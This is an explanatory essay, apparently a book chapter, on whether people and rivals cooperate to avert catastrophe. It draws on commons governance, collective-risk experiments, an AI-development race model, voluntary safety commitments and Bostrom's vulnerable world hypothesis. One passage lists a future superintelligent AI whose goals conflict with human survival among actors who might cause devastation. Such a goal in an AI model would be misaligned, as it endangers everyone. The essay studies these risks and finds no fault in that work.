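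Ostrom's cases had advantages that global problems lack. As Stern describes them, each resource had at most a few thousand users, who shared a culture and depended on the resource for much of their living. They suffered the damage themselves if they took too much, and they could learn from mistakes because a fishery or pasture can recover within a lifetime. Global resources have millions or billions of users, who often do not notice the harm they cause, and much of that harm falls on people in other countries or later generations. The table summarizes Stern's judgement of each principle.

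| Ostrom's principle | Does it carry over? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries for the resource and its users | No | The whole world is involved |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Possibly | Nobody can enforce rules everywhere |
| Users take part in making rules | Yes | Those who gain and those who lose are different people |
| Monitors answer to users | Yes | Monitors may depend on the firms they watch |
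| Graduated penalties | Yes | Few bodies have authority over violators abroad |
| Inexpensive ways to settle disputes | Yes | The parties have different legal systems |
| Governments let users make their own rules | Yes | Local users may push the costs onto outsiders |
| Several layers of organization | Yes | Local users may push the costs onto outsiders |

The principle about monitors needs the most care. A herder on patrol wants to catch people who overgraze because overgrazing harms him too. A large company is usually in the best position to monitor its own conduct, but it has a reason to report less harm than it causes. Stern therefore proposes monitors who are independent of the users and answer to everyone the harm might affect. Monitors can't easily be independent when they rely on those companies for money or essential information.

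Self-government can be harmful if the group making the rules doesn't suffer the consequences. Ostrom's herders had good reason to protect their own trees, but the developers of a dangerous technology could cooperate perfectly with one another and still agree on rules that leave everyone else at risk. Stern recommends that the people a technology affects, or at least a range of their representatives, help make the rules. He also thinks higher authorities may have to restrict local freedom in some respects.

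Stern's "yes" for graduated penalties seems too generous for a technology that could cause a catastrophe. A mild penalty for a first offence makes sense when a herder's cow has eaten some saplings, because the forest will survive and the herder may learn from it, but it is useless if the first offence kills millions of people. Graduated penalties can still work for the smaller breaches that come before a disaster, such as a missed inspection, an unreported accident or a sale to an unvetted customer. This depends on finding small breaches that reliably come before the large one, which is easier for an accident that follows years of carelessness than for a deliberate attack.

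Ostrom's herders also knew what they were guarding against, but *Generic Lessons about Risks*, a study of how societies respond to emerging technologies, points out that the dangers of a new technology may be unknown until they occur. The principles Stern adds for such cases include investing in science, bringing scientists together with the people a technology affects, and planning to revise the rules as knowledge improves. He also favours mixing different kinds of institution. One reason to do so, according to *Generic Lessons about Risks*, is that people who are good at evading rules find it harder to evade several kinds at once.

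In one respect, a new technology may be easier to govern than the climate. While only a few laboratories can build it, their staff may know one another, notice unusual behavior and care what their colleagues think. *Generic Lessons about Risks* suggests that developers usually know most about local work on a technology and may have some informal influence over each other. But this advantage lasts only while the technology is hard to build, and it helps little if the laboratories work in secret for rival governments.

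Openness can also be more dangerous with a technology than in a forest. If a herder tells everyone where the young trees are dying, the others can help protect them. A biologist who explains exactly what makes a virus more dangerous helps other laboratories take precautions, but also helps anyone who wants to use the virus as a weapon.

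## Do higher stakes make people and rivals cooperate more?

The herders of the Bale Mountains had a selfish reason to protect their young trees, because they would suffer if the forest died. A catastrophe would hurt nearly everyone, so perhaps nearly everyone has a similar reason to prevent one. In the ordinary public goods game, people gain by free riding, but if free riding would probably ruin them along with everyone else, even a selfish person might contribute. This hopeful argument implies that the most dangerous technologies should be the easiest to restrain by consent.

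### Games in which failure ruins everyone

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested whether higher stakes make people cooperate more. Groups of six students had ten rounds to fill a shared account. Each student started with €40 and could pay in €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the account reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability they knew in advance. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

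| Chance of losing everything after failure | Expected earnings if nobody pays | Earnings if everybody pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 percent, groups could expect to earn more by not paying, and none reached the target. At 90 percent, a group in which everyone paid a fair share could expect to earn five times as much as one in which nobody paid, but half of the groups still missed the target.

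Suppose a player facing the 90 percent risk expects the other five to pay €100 in total. He can complete the target with €20 and keep €20, or pay nothing and keep €4 on average, so paying is in his own interest. If he expects the others to pay only €70, even his whole €40 would not reach the target, and he does best to pay nothing. The risk makes the problem close to an assurance dilemma, where cooperation depends on trust. He may also hold back in the hope that frightened partners will cover his share.

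*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence for the hopeful argument. In the experiment, 286 people in Spain played a similar game once a day for 28 days, in groups of six that changed daily. Each player received 100 points a day, and a group had to contribute 300 in total to be safe. If it fell short, its players had a 90 percent chance of losing that day's points in one half of the experiment and a 60 percent chance in the other. Groups reached the target 75 percent of the time at the higher risk and 48 percent of the time at the lower one. Average contributions differed much less, at 52 and 48 points, but each player's fair share was 50, so a small difference in giving often decided whether a group succeeded.

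Norms also grew stronger under the higher risk: players' beliefs about what people gave and ought to give became more accurate and more alike. When the risk later fell, cooperation declined only slowly. Szekely and colleagues also asked players what they would give in groups with different habits and opinions. On average, players would give 34 points if most of the others gave less than half and thought that was enough. They would give 44 if most of the others gave at least half, and 49 if the others gave less but thought everyone should give at least half. In Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment, by contrast, hearing what others thought people should do had no such effect. Opinions may have counted for more in Szekely's groups because every member stood to lose from a failure.

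Even the higher success rate would be poor protection against a disaster that can happen only once. Groups facing a 90 percent risk failed a quarter of the time, so their chance of losing everything was about 22.5 percent a day (0.25 × 0.9). If one such loss had ended the game, a group would have had about a 3 percent chance of lasting 14 days.

A frightening situation does not seem to make people more cooperative in general. In *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (2024), Vriens, Szekely and colleagues repeated the experiment with 293 new participants in June 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They expected more cooperation than in 2018, but contributions and success rates were about the same, and norms were only slightly stronger. Contributing points could not protect anybody from the virus, so people may cooperate more when their own contribution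 helps to avert a danger, without becoming more willing to cooperate on other things.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Players in these games knew exactly how much was enough. With a new technology, people may not know how many laboratories can work with a pathogen, or how much they can publish about it, before a disaster becomes likely.

Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, studied this problem with 750 people in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, and everyone lost 90 percent of what they had left if the group's contributions stayed below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 and the other four players each give 20. A player who gives 18 makes the group miss the threshold and ends with 2.2 tokens, while one who gives 20 keeps 20, so each player does better by giving the full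 amount.

If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 50 to 150, with equal probability, total contributions of 100 avert the disaster about half the time, and each player earns 11 tokens on average. A player who gives 18 instead of 20 lowers the group's chance of success by only about 2 percentage points. His expected earnings rise to 11.7, while the other four players together lose about 1.4. Free riding is again profitable, even though the disaster is as bad as before. In the researchers' model, players who cared only about their own earnings would give 66 tokens in total, enough to succeed about 16 percent of the time. The group would do best by giving 119, which would succeed about 69 percent of the time.

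In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold was small and fail when it was large, with a sharp dividing line between the two. Their experiment strongly supported the prediction. In an earlier experiment, published in 2012, they had found that fear of a known threshold made cooperation almost certain, even when players did not know how bad the damage would be, but that cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports similar results. It found that every group succeeded with a known threshold, and that groups did especially badly when they did not even know how likely each possible threshold was. People who govern a new technology usually don't know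 those likelihoods either.

Real groups sometimes do better than selfish players would. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, players could announce their plans, and groups that knew only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 gave about as much as groups that knew it was 100. This did not hold for a more demanding target. When groups knew the threshold was 150, which required each player to give 30 of his 40 tokens, only 64 percent gave enough. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, 28 percent gave 150.

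Warnings that arrived halfway through had limited success. Some groups started with a threshold range of 50 to 150 and then learned that the threshold was close to 150. They gave much more in the remaining rounds, but at most 36 percent of them reached 150, not significantly more than among groups that faced a range of 100 to 200 throughout. The limit on contributions per round made it hard to catch up. A group that had given 60 tokens by the midpoint had to give 90 of the 100 it still could to reach 150. A warning about a dangerous technology may likewise come after companies and governments have built what they would need to give up.

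### Unequal groups and promises

States and companies that share a danger rarely have equal resources, and they may disagree about who should pay. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of this inequality with 240 students, who played a version of Milinski's game with a 50 percent risk. A computer chose everyone's contributions in the first three rounds. In some groups it took €2 per round from each player, while in others it took €4 per round from half of the players and nothing from the rest. The second method left three rich players with €40 each and three poor players with €28 each. Players in some groups could also make two nonbinding announcements of how much they planned to give.

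| | Groups that succeeded without pledges | Groups that succeeded with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rich and poor players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality makes an equal division of the remaining cost unattractive to the poor. If everyone gives another €14, a poor player keeps €14, the same amount he could expect from giving nothing and risking the loss. A rich player keeps €26, compared with an expected €20 if he gives nothing. Successful groups solved this by having the rich pay more, often from the first round in which players had a choice. Ninety percent of the poor thought the rich should pay more, but only 62 percent of the rich did.

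With only ten groups of each type, the exact success rates are uncertain. But groups with rich and poor players kept surprisingly close to their pledges. After the second announcement, they promised an average of €32.60 and gave €31.80. A promise is easier to keep in this game than in an ordinary social dilemma because a player who expects the others to do their part often gains by contributing too. Pledges also need updating. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, pledges made at the start of the game poorly predicted what groups eventually gave, and those made at the midpoint were much more accurate.

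### Larger sums of money

The sums in these experiments were small, and people might behave differently when a choice could change their lives. In most laboratory games, raising the stakes to several weeks' wages has little effect on average behavior, but television game shows provide evidence from much larger sums.

On the British game show *Golden Balls*, two finalists secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, each took half. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) analysed the choices of 574 finalists. The jackpots averaged about £13,400, and the largest was £100,150. Overall, 53 percent of finalists chose to split. The rate fell as the jackpot rose towards the median of £4,300, then levelled off at around 45 percent. On the American show *Friend or Foe*,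 where prizes ranged from $200 to $16,000, cooperation did not vary with the size of the prize.

People therefore still cooperate when large sums are at stake, but not reliably. Pairs of finalists on *Golden Balls* lost about £1.07 million of a possible £3.85 million because both stole, according to a calculation from the show's average jackpots and winnings. Finalists who promised to split were much more likely to do so, but their opponents were no more likely to split. The rules may explain this, since stealing wins a player an extra half of the jackpot if the opponent splits and makes no difference to the player's winnings if the opponent steals.

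The show is a poor model of catastrophe. A bigger jackpot increases both what a player can gain by stealing and what the two players lose if both steal, whereas a higher risk in Milinski's game increased only the expected loss from failure. Losing finalists also lost none of their own money, and nobody outside the studio was harmed. The television audience may have made some players kinder and others more anxious not to look foolish. The results are more relevant to technologies that offer both a large prize and a large danger, because higher stakes also make cheating more tempting there.

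### Racing for a dangerous prize

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race for such a prize in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

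A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the next team, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its rival would expect a value of 0.3 from staying behind (0.6 × 0.5). By cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, the rival could win and expect almost 0.4, so it would overtake. The leader must therefore cut its safety to 0.4, where staying behind and overtaking are both worth 0.2 to the rival. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent at an enmity of 1, 60 percent at 0.5 and zero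 at 0.2 or below.

More teams usually make the race closer, which leaves the leader less room for safety. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

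Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams that know they are close also know that a small cut in safety could decide it. Uncertainty makes the race safer by hiding the advantage a team would gain from cutting corners. In the threshold games, uncertainty reduced cooperation because it hid the harm that one player's free riding would do.

The model is a serious problem for the hopeful argument. Every team knows that a disaster would be as bad for itself as for the others, and they race anyway. Fear of disaster restrains a team only to the extent that it would accept a rival winning safely. But this result depends on the strong assumptions that there is a single prize, that taking precautions always slows a team down, and that teams cannot make agreements or penalize one another. The model also assumes that teams learn about each other's capabilities but not their precautions. If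 teams could inspect precautions and respond to breaches, openness might reduce the danger instead.

### Promises with penalties attached

*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han et al., 2022) models developers racing for supremacy in some field. The developers can work safely, or take risks and move faster, and they have a way to make agreements. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which simulated players tend to copy others who earn more, so profitable strategies spread.

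The best policy in the model depends on how risky speed is. If accidents are very likely, developers choose safety out of self-interest. If accidents are rare enough, society gains more from fast innovation than it loses from accidents, so penalizing all risk-taking does harm. Between these cases, racing benefits the developer but hurts society. Because a regulator may not know which case it faces, Han and colleagues let developers choose whether to sign a safety agreement, and penalized only those who signed and then cut corners. This worked well across the whole range of risks, unlike penalties on all risk-taking.

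Parties enter these commitments voluntarily, but someone must then detect and penalize violations. This makes the commitments more like contracts than like the pledges AI companies usually sign. The model's case against blanket regulation is also weakest for technology that could cause a catastrophe, because it depends on situations in which moving fast is worth the accidents.

In related models, signing an agreement does little to increase cooperation unless rewards or penalties back it. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, let players sign an agreement and then cooperate, defect or walk away. Players were more willing to sign because they could leave. But once signing had even a small cost, cooperation fell almost to zero, and most players walked away whether or not they had signed. Cooperation became common when an institution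 paid signers who cooperated a large enough reward, about three quarters of what each player earned from mutual cooperation. When the institution also rewarded signers who walked away, some signed and left just to collect the reward. A safety pact would have the same weakness if companies got good publicity for joining and could withdraw before they had to do anything expensive.

*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) studies a game in which two firms do best if they adopt different technologies and share the gains. Rewards for keeping such an agreement produced more coordination than punishments with the same budget, especially when the budget was small. In one version of the game, coordination fell towards zero as the institution funding the rewards shifted money from getting firms to comply to getting them to sign.

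It is doubtful whether rewards would also beat punishments in practice. Ogbo and colleagues assume that a unit of punishment costs the institution as much as a unit of reward, but a credible threat can be much cheaper because the institution has to carry it out only when somebody cheats. All of these models also assume that the institution can tell who complied, but in practice a company could hide a failed safety test and still collect the reward.

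### Can journalists do the work of regulators?

If no regulator monitors companies, bad publicity might punish the careless ones instead. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which developers make safe or unsafe products. Users can adopt every product, refuse every product, or follow the media. Good media investigate developers, and their users pay for this, while bad media are free but no more accurate than a coin toss.

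In one of their examples, a developer earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product, safety costs 0.1, and good media are right 90 percent of the time. If all users follow good media, a safe developer earns 0.26 per user on average (0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1), while an unsafe one earns 0.04. If the media are right only 60 percent of the time, the unsafe developer earns more than the safe one, 0.16 compared with 0.14.

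Developers therefore make safe products only if users can afford accurate reporting and safety does not cost developers too much. The outcome also depends on the market's starting point. With one set of costs, a market that started with half of its developers making safe products kept producing them, while one that started with 45 percent collapsed until nobody made safe products and nobody adopted any. With another set of costs, 39 percent of more than a million starting points led to this collapse. Smaller simulated markets could escape it because some players occasionally tried a new strategy at random.

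Even successful markets went through cycles. Good reporting made most products safe, so users stopped paying for it and trusted everything. Unsafe developers then entered the market, until users had reason to check products again. Such cycles are tolerable if a bad product gives someone poor health advice, but one careless period could be enough for a catastrophe. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also model only harm to users, who can refuse the product, so their model does not cover a catastrophe that harms outsiders.

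## Why can a few uncooperative actors decide the outcome?

One careless period can be enough to cause a catastrophe, and so can one careless or hostile actor. How much damage one actor can do depends on how individual choices combine. In the public goods game, contributions are added together, so a free rider makes the group poorer, but the group keeps most of the gains from cooperation. Some other goods are lost if even one person fails to protect them.

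### Total effort, thresholds and weakest links

Economists traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of what individuals provide. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules also matter in practice. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution. For example, if each family on a low island maintains the dike on its own land, the sea comes in over the lowest dike, however high the others are. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough for everybody. The collective-risk games described earlier used a threshold instead, so some players could give too little as long as others made up the difference.

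Suppose ten laboratories could each do something dangerous, and each independently holds back with the same probability. The table uses two values for this probability from the climate game, 0.92 (the highest national cooperation rate) and 0.69 (the world average).

| What the outcome depends on | Each holds back with probability 0.92 | Each holds back with probability 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort: average share of the full benefit | 92% | 69% |
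| Threshold: chance that at least seven of the ten hold back | 99% | 62% |
| Weakest link: chance that all ten hold back | 43% | 2% |

These rates are only illustrative, because people's answers in a telephone survey about $30 cannot show how often laboratories would restrain themselves, but the same arithmetic applies to any rates. If the outcome depends on total effort, the less cooperative group still gets three quarters of what the more cooperative group gets. If a single uncooperative member is enough to cause failure, the less cooperative group almost always fails, and the more cooperative group fails more often than not. For a 90 percent chance that all ten laboratories hold back, each must do so with a probability of 0.99. With a hundred laboratories, each would need a probability of 0.999.

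Weakest-link problems favour voluntary cooperation in one respect. Unlike a free rider in the public goods game, a family that neglects its dike suffers for it, because its own house floods too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) therefore predicted that free riding would be rarest under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, and its experiments strongly confirmed this.

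The incentive works only on people who want the public good and trust everyone else to protect it. It does not restrain someone who wants the island to flood. Even a laboratory that wants the good makes a difference by holding back only if all the others do too. If nine other laboratories each independently hold back with a probability of 0.92, a tenth laboratory's restraint makes a difference 47 percent of the time. If that probability is 0.69, it makes a difference only 3.5 percent of the time, and a laboratory that finds restraint burdensome may well decide that it is pointless.

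### When many people could cause a disaster

If each of *n* people attempts a deliberate attack with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a million people have some destructive capability and each has a one in a million chance of trying to use it, the chance that somebody tries is 63 percent. Halving *p* still leaves a chance of 39 percent.

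| People with the capability | Chance of an attempt if *p* is one in a million | Chance of an attempt if *p* is one in two million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 99.3% |

The chance that somebody attempts an attack depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, the average number of attempts. Halving this average nearly halves the risk when the average is far below one, but hardly changes it when the average is far above one. Cutting the number of people with access to a tenth reduces the risk about as much as making everyone ten times less likely to attack.

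If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, however, the chance that at least one of the million people carries out a successful attack falls from 63 percent to 1 percent.

The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which they often do not. A war or an economic collapse can push many people towards violence at once, members of a group share beliefs and plans, and attackers copy one another. Suppose that *p* is zero in calm times and two in a million in a crisis, and that calm and crisis are equally likely. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one attempt among a million people falls from 63 to 43 percent. In a crisis, however, there are two attempts on average instead of one. Bostrom expects imitation to matter a great deal, because after one attack everybody would know it was possible. Imitation cannot make the first attack more likely, but it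 matters if devastating civilization would take several attacks.

### Which motives matter?

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology, if it keeps developing, will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition, which he thinks describes the present world, by three features:

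- States have limited power to prevent crime. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose it.
- The world has limited power to govern itself. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states believe their vital security is at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors belong to the apocalyptic residual, who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

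Bostrom then distinguishes several types of vulnerability, and a different part of the range of human motives matters in each.

In a type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anybody could easily build a nuclear bomb. One person destroying a city would not bring down civilization, but hundreds of people each destroying one might, even if they never coordinated. A technology that is harder to use can be just as dangerous if a single success would kill billions. Making everyone else kinder would not directly help, because the danger comes only from the most destructive people.

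A type-2a vulnerability gives a few powerful actors, usually states, both the ability to devastate civilization and a reason to use it. Suppose each of two rivals could destroy the other's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. Each might then strike first out of fear that the other was about to, even if neither wanted a war. The outcome depends on the fears and ambitions of a few leaders, which can be quite ordinary. Bostrom remarks that such a situation would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He also classes some races to build powerful AI, like the one described earlier, as type-2a vulnerabilities.

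In what Bostrom calls a type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little damage, and the total is devastating. His example is a version of global warming much worse than the real one. Of his types, this is the closest to the public goods game, and the motives of typical people decide the outcome. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a certain percentage of their income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent would tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2 percent instead of 1, that would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1 and 2 percent.

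Bostrom adds a type 0, in which a technology has a hidden danger and people who mean no harm trigger it. In 1954, for example, an American hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times as much energy as the scientists had calculated. The consequences were serious but local. Bostrom worries that the consequences of a similar mistake about a different technology might not be local.

A country's average cooperation rate is most informative about type 2b vulnerabilities, where many people's small actions add up to a catastrophe, and almost useless for type 1, where one person or a small group can cause it. The same technology can move between types. If only a few states can make a weapon, the main danger is that they have a reason to use it. If the weapon later becomes easy to make, the motives of millions of individuals also matter.

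### Would halving the apocalyptic residual halve the risk?

Bostrom thinks that halving the number of dangerous people (the "apocalyptic residual") would more plausibly reduce the risk from type-1 vulnerabilities by 5 or 10 percent than by half, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology might be. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers the maximum about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive.

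Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people. The number of successful attackers needed to reach it varies enormously.

| Deaths each attacker can cause | Attackers needed to kill 1.2 billion people |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone | 1 |

If 1,000 people would attack, they would devastate civilization in every case but the first. The same is true of 500 people, so halving the number of attackers makes no difference in this simple version.

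A smoother version gives a figure in Bostrom's range. Suppose the number of attackers needed is equally likely to fall in each of four ranges: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000. Then 1,000 attackers are enough in three of the four ranges, so the chance of devastation is 75 percent. With 500 attackers, the chance is log 500 ÷ log 10,000, or 67.5 percent. The difference is log 2 ÷ log 10,000, or about 7.5 percentage points. It would be 10 points if the uncertainty covered three factors of ten instead of four, and 5 points if it covered six.

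Bostrom's conclusion depends on there being many attackers to begin with. With 10 attackers instead of 1,000, halving their number lowers the chance of devastation from 25 to 17.5 percent, a reduction of nearly a third. In the earlier example, where one attempt was expected, halving *p* reduced the chance of an attempt by more than a third. His figure of 5 to 10 percent is therefore reasonable for a technology available to almost everyone, but too pessimistic for one that only a few thousand specialists can use. Bostrom thinks choosing those specialists carefully could make a real difference while access is still limited.

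### How many people would destroy civilization?

Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat could deter. In a world of about 8 billion people, that would be more than 8,000. He offers no measurement, but argues that people and their circumstances are so diverse that, for any act, however immoral or self-defeating, someone would choose to do it. He lists ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity as possible motives.

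Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, reason in the same way but are much more sceptical about the danger. They think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would decide to exterminate humanity. Human diversity makes it very likely that such people exist, but it doesn't show whether they are one in a million, which would be 8,000 people, or one in a billion, which would be eight. If a million people were capable of an attempt, the chance that at least one would make it is 63 percent at the first rate and 0.1 percent at the second.

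Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, approached the question by asking what kinds of people would press a "doomsday button" if everyone had one. Someone who wanted human extinction would have to accept his own death and also want everybody else to die. This rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and usually intend their side to survive. Torres also considered people who might do civilization permanent damage without wanting extinction, and arrived at five categories:

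- Religious terrorists, especially those who believe they must help to bring about the end of the world.
- Ecoterrorists who think that the planet would be better off without people or without industry.
- Idiosyncratic actors with private grievances or delusions.
- Rogue states that might impose a lasting tyranny.
- A future superintelligent AI whose goals conflict with human survival.

Torres thinks idiosyncratic actors may be the most numerous. One example is Marvin Heemeyer, a welder in Colorado who fell out with his town over planning rules. In 2004 he armoured a bulldozer and spent two hours knocking down buildings before killing himself. Nobody else died, and some sympathetic residents said he had tried not to hurt anyone. Torres asks what someone like him might do with a grudge against civilization and a much more powerful weapon.

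However, Heemeyer hated only a town, and hating all of humanity is far more extreme. More worryingly, *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026), a review of research on who might cause a global catastrophe, reports that one of the two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind. It also links a man's 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, to "efilism", an ideology that opposes bringing new life into the world. Such people exist, but two or three cases cannot show how common they are. Most people who would press the button have probably never done anything to reveal it, and some who say they would press it probably wouldn't.

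Torres found no notable group that wanted both to die and to kill everyone else. Members of Heaven's Gate, an American cult, killed only themselves, while more violent cults usually expected some of their members to survive. But a group can do enormous harm without wanting extinction. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) later sorted dangerous actors by whether they wanted to kill much of humanity, destroy civilization, start an apocalyptic war or cause extinction. Achieving any of the first three could meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, so the button test leaves out some dangerous actors.

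The size of the uncooperative minority probably also varies with circumstances. FJehn cites research on British elections which suggests that extremism grows when people feel threatened. A disaster, or even fear of one, might therefore increase the number of people willing to cause another.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the group that writers on this subject cite most often. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, became absorbed in apocalyptic literature. After failing to win seats in parliament, the cult turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. They killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to Kallenborn and Ackerman.

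Aum's biological weapons program was the most extensive discovered outside a government, according to Bleek in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*. It failed repeatedly, but the cult did not give up. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), who drew on key insiders' accounts for *Aum Shinrikyo*, also stress the cult's difficulties in producing weapons.

Bostrom treats Aum as evidence that some people are willing to use terrible weapons, and that a world in which such weapons were only moderately difficult to make would probably not last more than a few years. Sceptics treat it as evidence that even an organized and persistent group can fall far short of its ambitions. Both can be right, because Aum had the motive but lacked the ability. They disagree about how long groups like Aum will continue to lack it.

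It is less clear that Aum belonged to the apocalyptic residual. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that Asahara came to believe the cult must start the apocalypse itself. But according to FJehn's summary, the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members in and out of prison after the attack and concluded that they expected others to start a nuclear war. They hoped to survive it, rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. If so, they had something to lose, and a credible threat might have deterred at least some of them. However, people who expect to survive a catastrophe may also be more willing to cause one than people who expect to die in it.

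### Motive, skill and means rarely coincide

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term. Those who have wanted to do so have had far more ambition than ability. An attack on that scale would probably need several people working together, so the number of uncooperative people is less alarming than it looks. A lone individual can have any private reason for wanting the world to end, but a group needs a reason its members can share, and very few ideologies provide one. Each recruit is also another person who might make a mistake or talk to the police.

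Attackers also face a weakest-link problem, because they must get every step right. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson built this into a model of biological risk, which FJehn describes. An attacker must have an idea, carry it out, test it, avoid capture and operate on a large scale, and each step is harder for someone with few resources. Suppose there are ten steps. Someone with a 50 percent chance of completing each one succeeds about once in a thousand attempts (0.5^10), while someone with a 90 percent chance succeeds about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). One capable attacker is then as dangerous as more than 350 weak ones. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that, for now, a few powerful actors are a greater danger than many weak ones, although this could change if technology makes the steps much easier.

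The most dangerous uncooperative actors may be large institutions and their leaders. FJehn, drawing on work by Luke Kemp, argues that large institutions create most of the risk because only they can build nuclear arsenals or the most advanced AI. Their leaders rarely want a catastrophe, but they may accept some risk of one for profit or to keep up with a rival. A leader who is also cruel or indifferent to suffering is more dangerous still. FJehn cites a report by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, which argues that dictators with such traits, including Hitler and Stalin, caused some of the worst atrocities in history. These dictators could order others to make weapons for them.

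Researchers can also overestimate the number of apocalyptic terrorists. FJehn cites Justin Meggitt's warning that the label "apocalyptic" produces false positives. Extremist groups such as Islamic State use talk of the end of the world flexibly, sometimes to attract recruits or keep members during hard times, and their members disagree about it.

This reassuring picture has two important exceptions. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a group with modest skills could sabotage efforts to prevent a catastrophe, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. The catastrophe would already have to be on its way, so the timing would have to be exactly right. Terrorists could also do great harm without intending to, if a frightened government responded to an attack by abandoning its own safeguards.

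The sceptical case is also weakest about the future. In their 2023 estimate, Kallenborn and Ackerman named AI among the advances that might lower the barriers considerably. AI has become far more capable since then, so their assessment of what small groups can do deserves less confidence than it did. The danger also depends on what scientists have yet to discover. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers the opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, a "Friendly World" in which nobody is likely to discover a technology that makes ruin almost inevitable. He thinks much of the disagreement about catastrophic risk is ultimately about whether simple, immensely destructive "recipes for ruin" exist.

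Experience alone cannot show whether a few people could cause a catastrophe. Nielsen imagines a planet where the air smothers ordinary fires but the sand would burn fiercely if lit. Its inhabitants would have no reason to suspect the danger until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, after which any of them could start a fire that consumed everything. The absence of natural disasters of this kind on Earth is weak evidence about what deliberate research could find, because people who understand a subject search much more efficiently than chance does.

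### When well-meaning actors make mistakes

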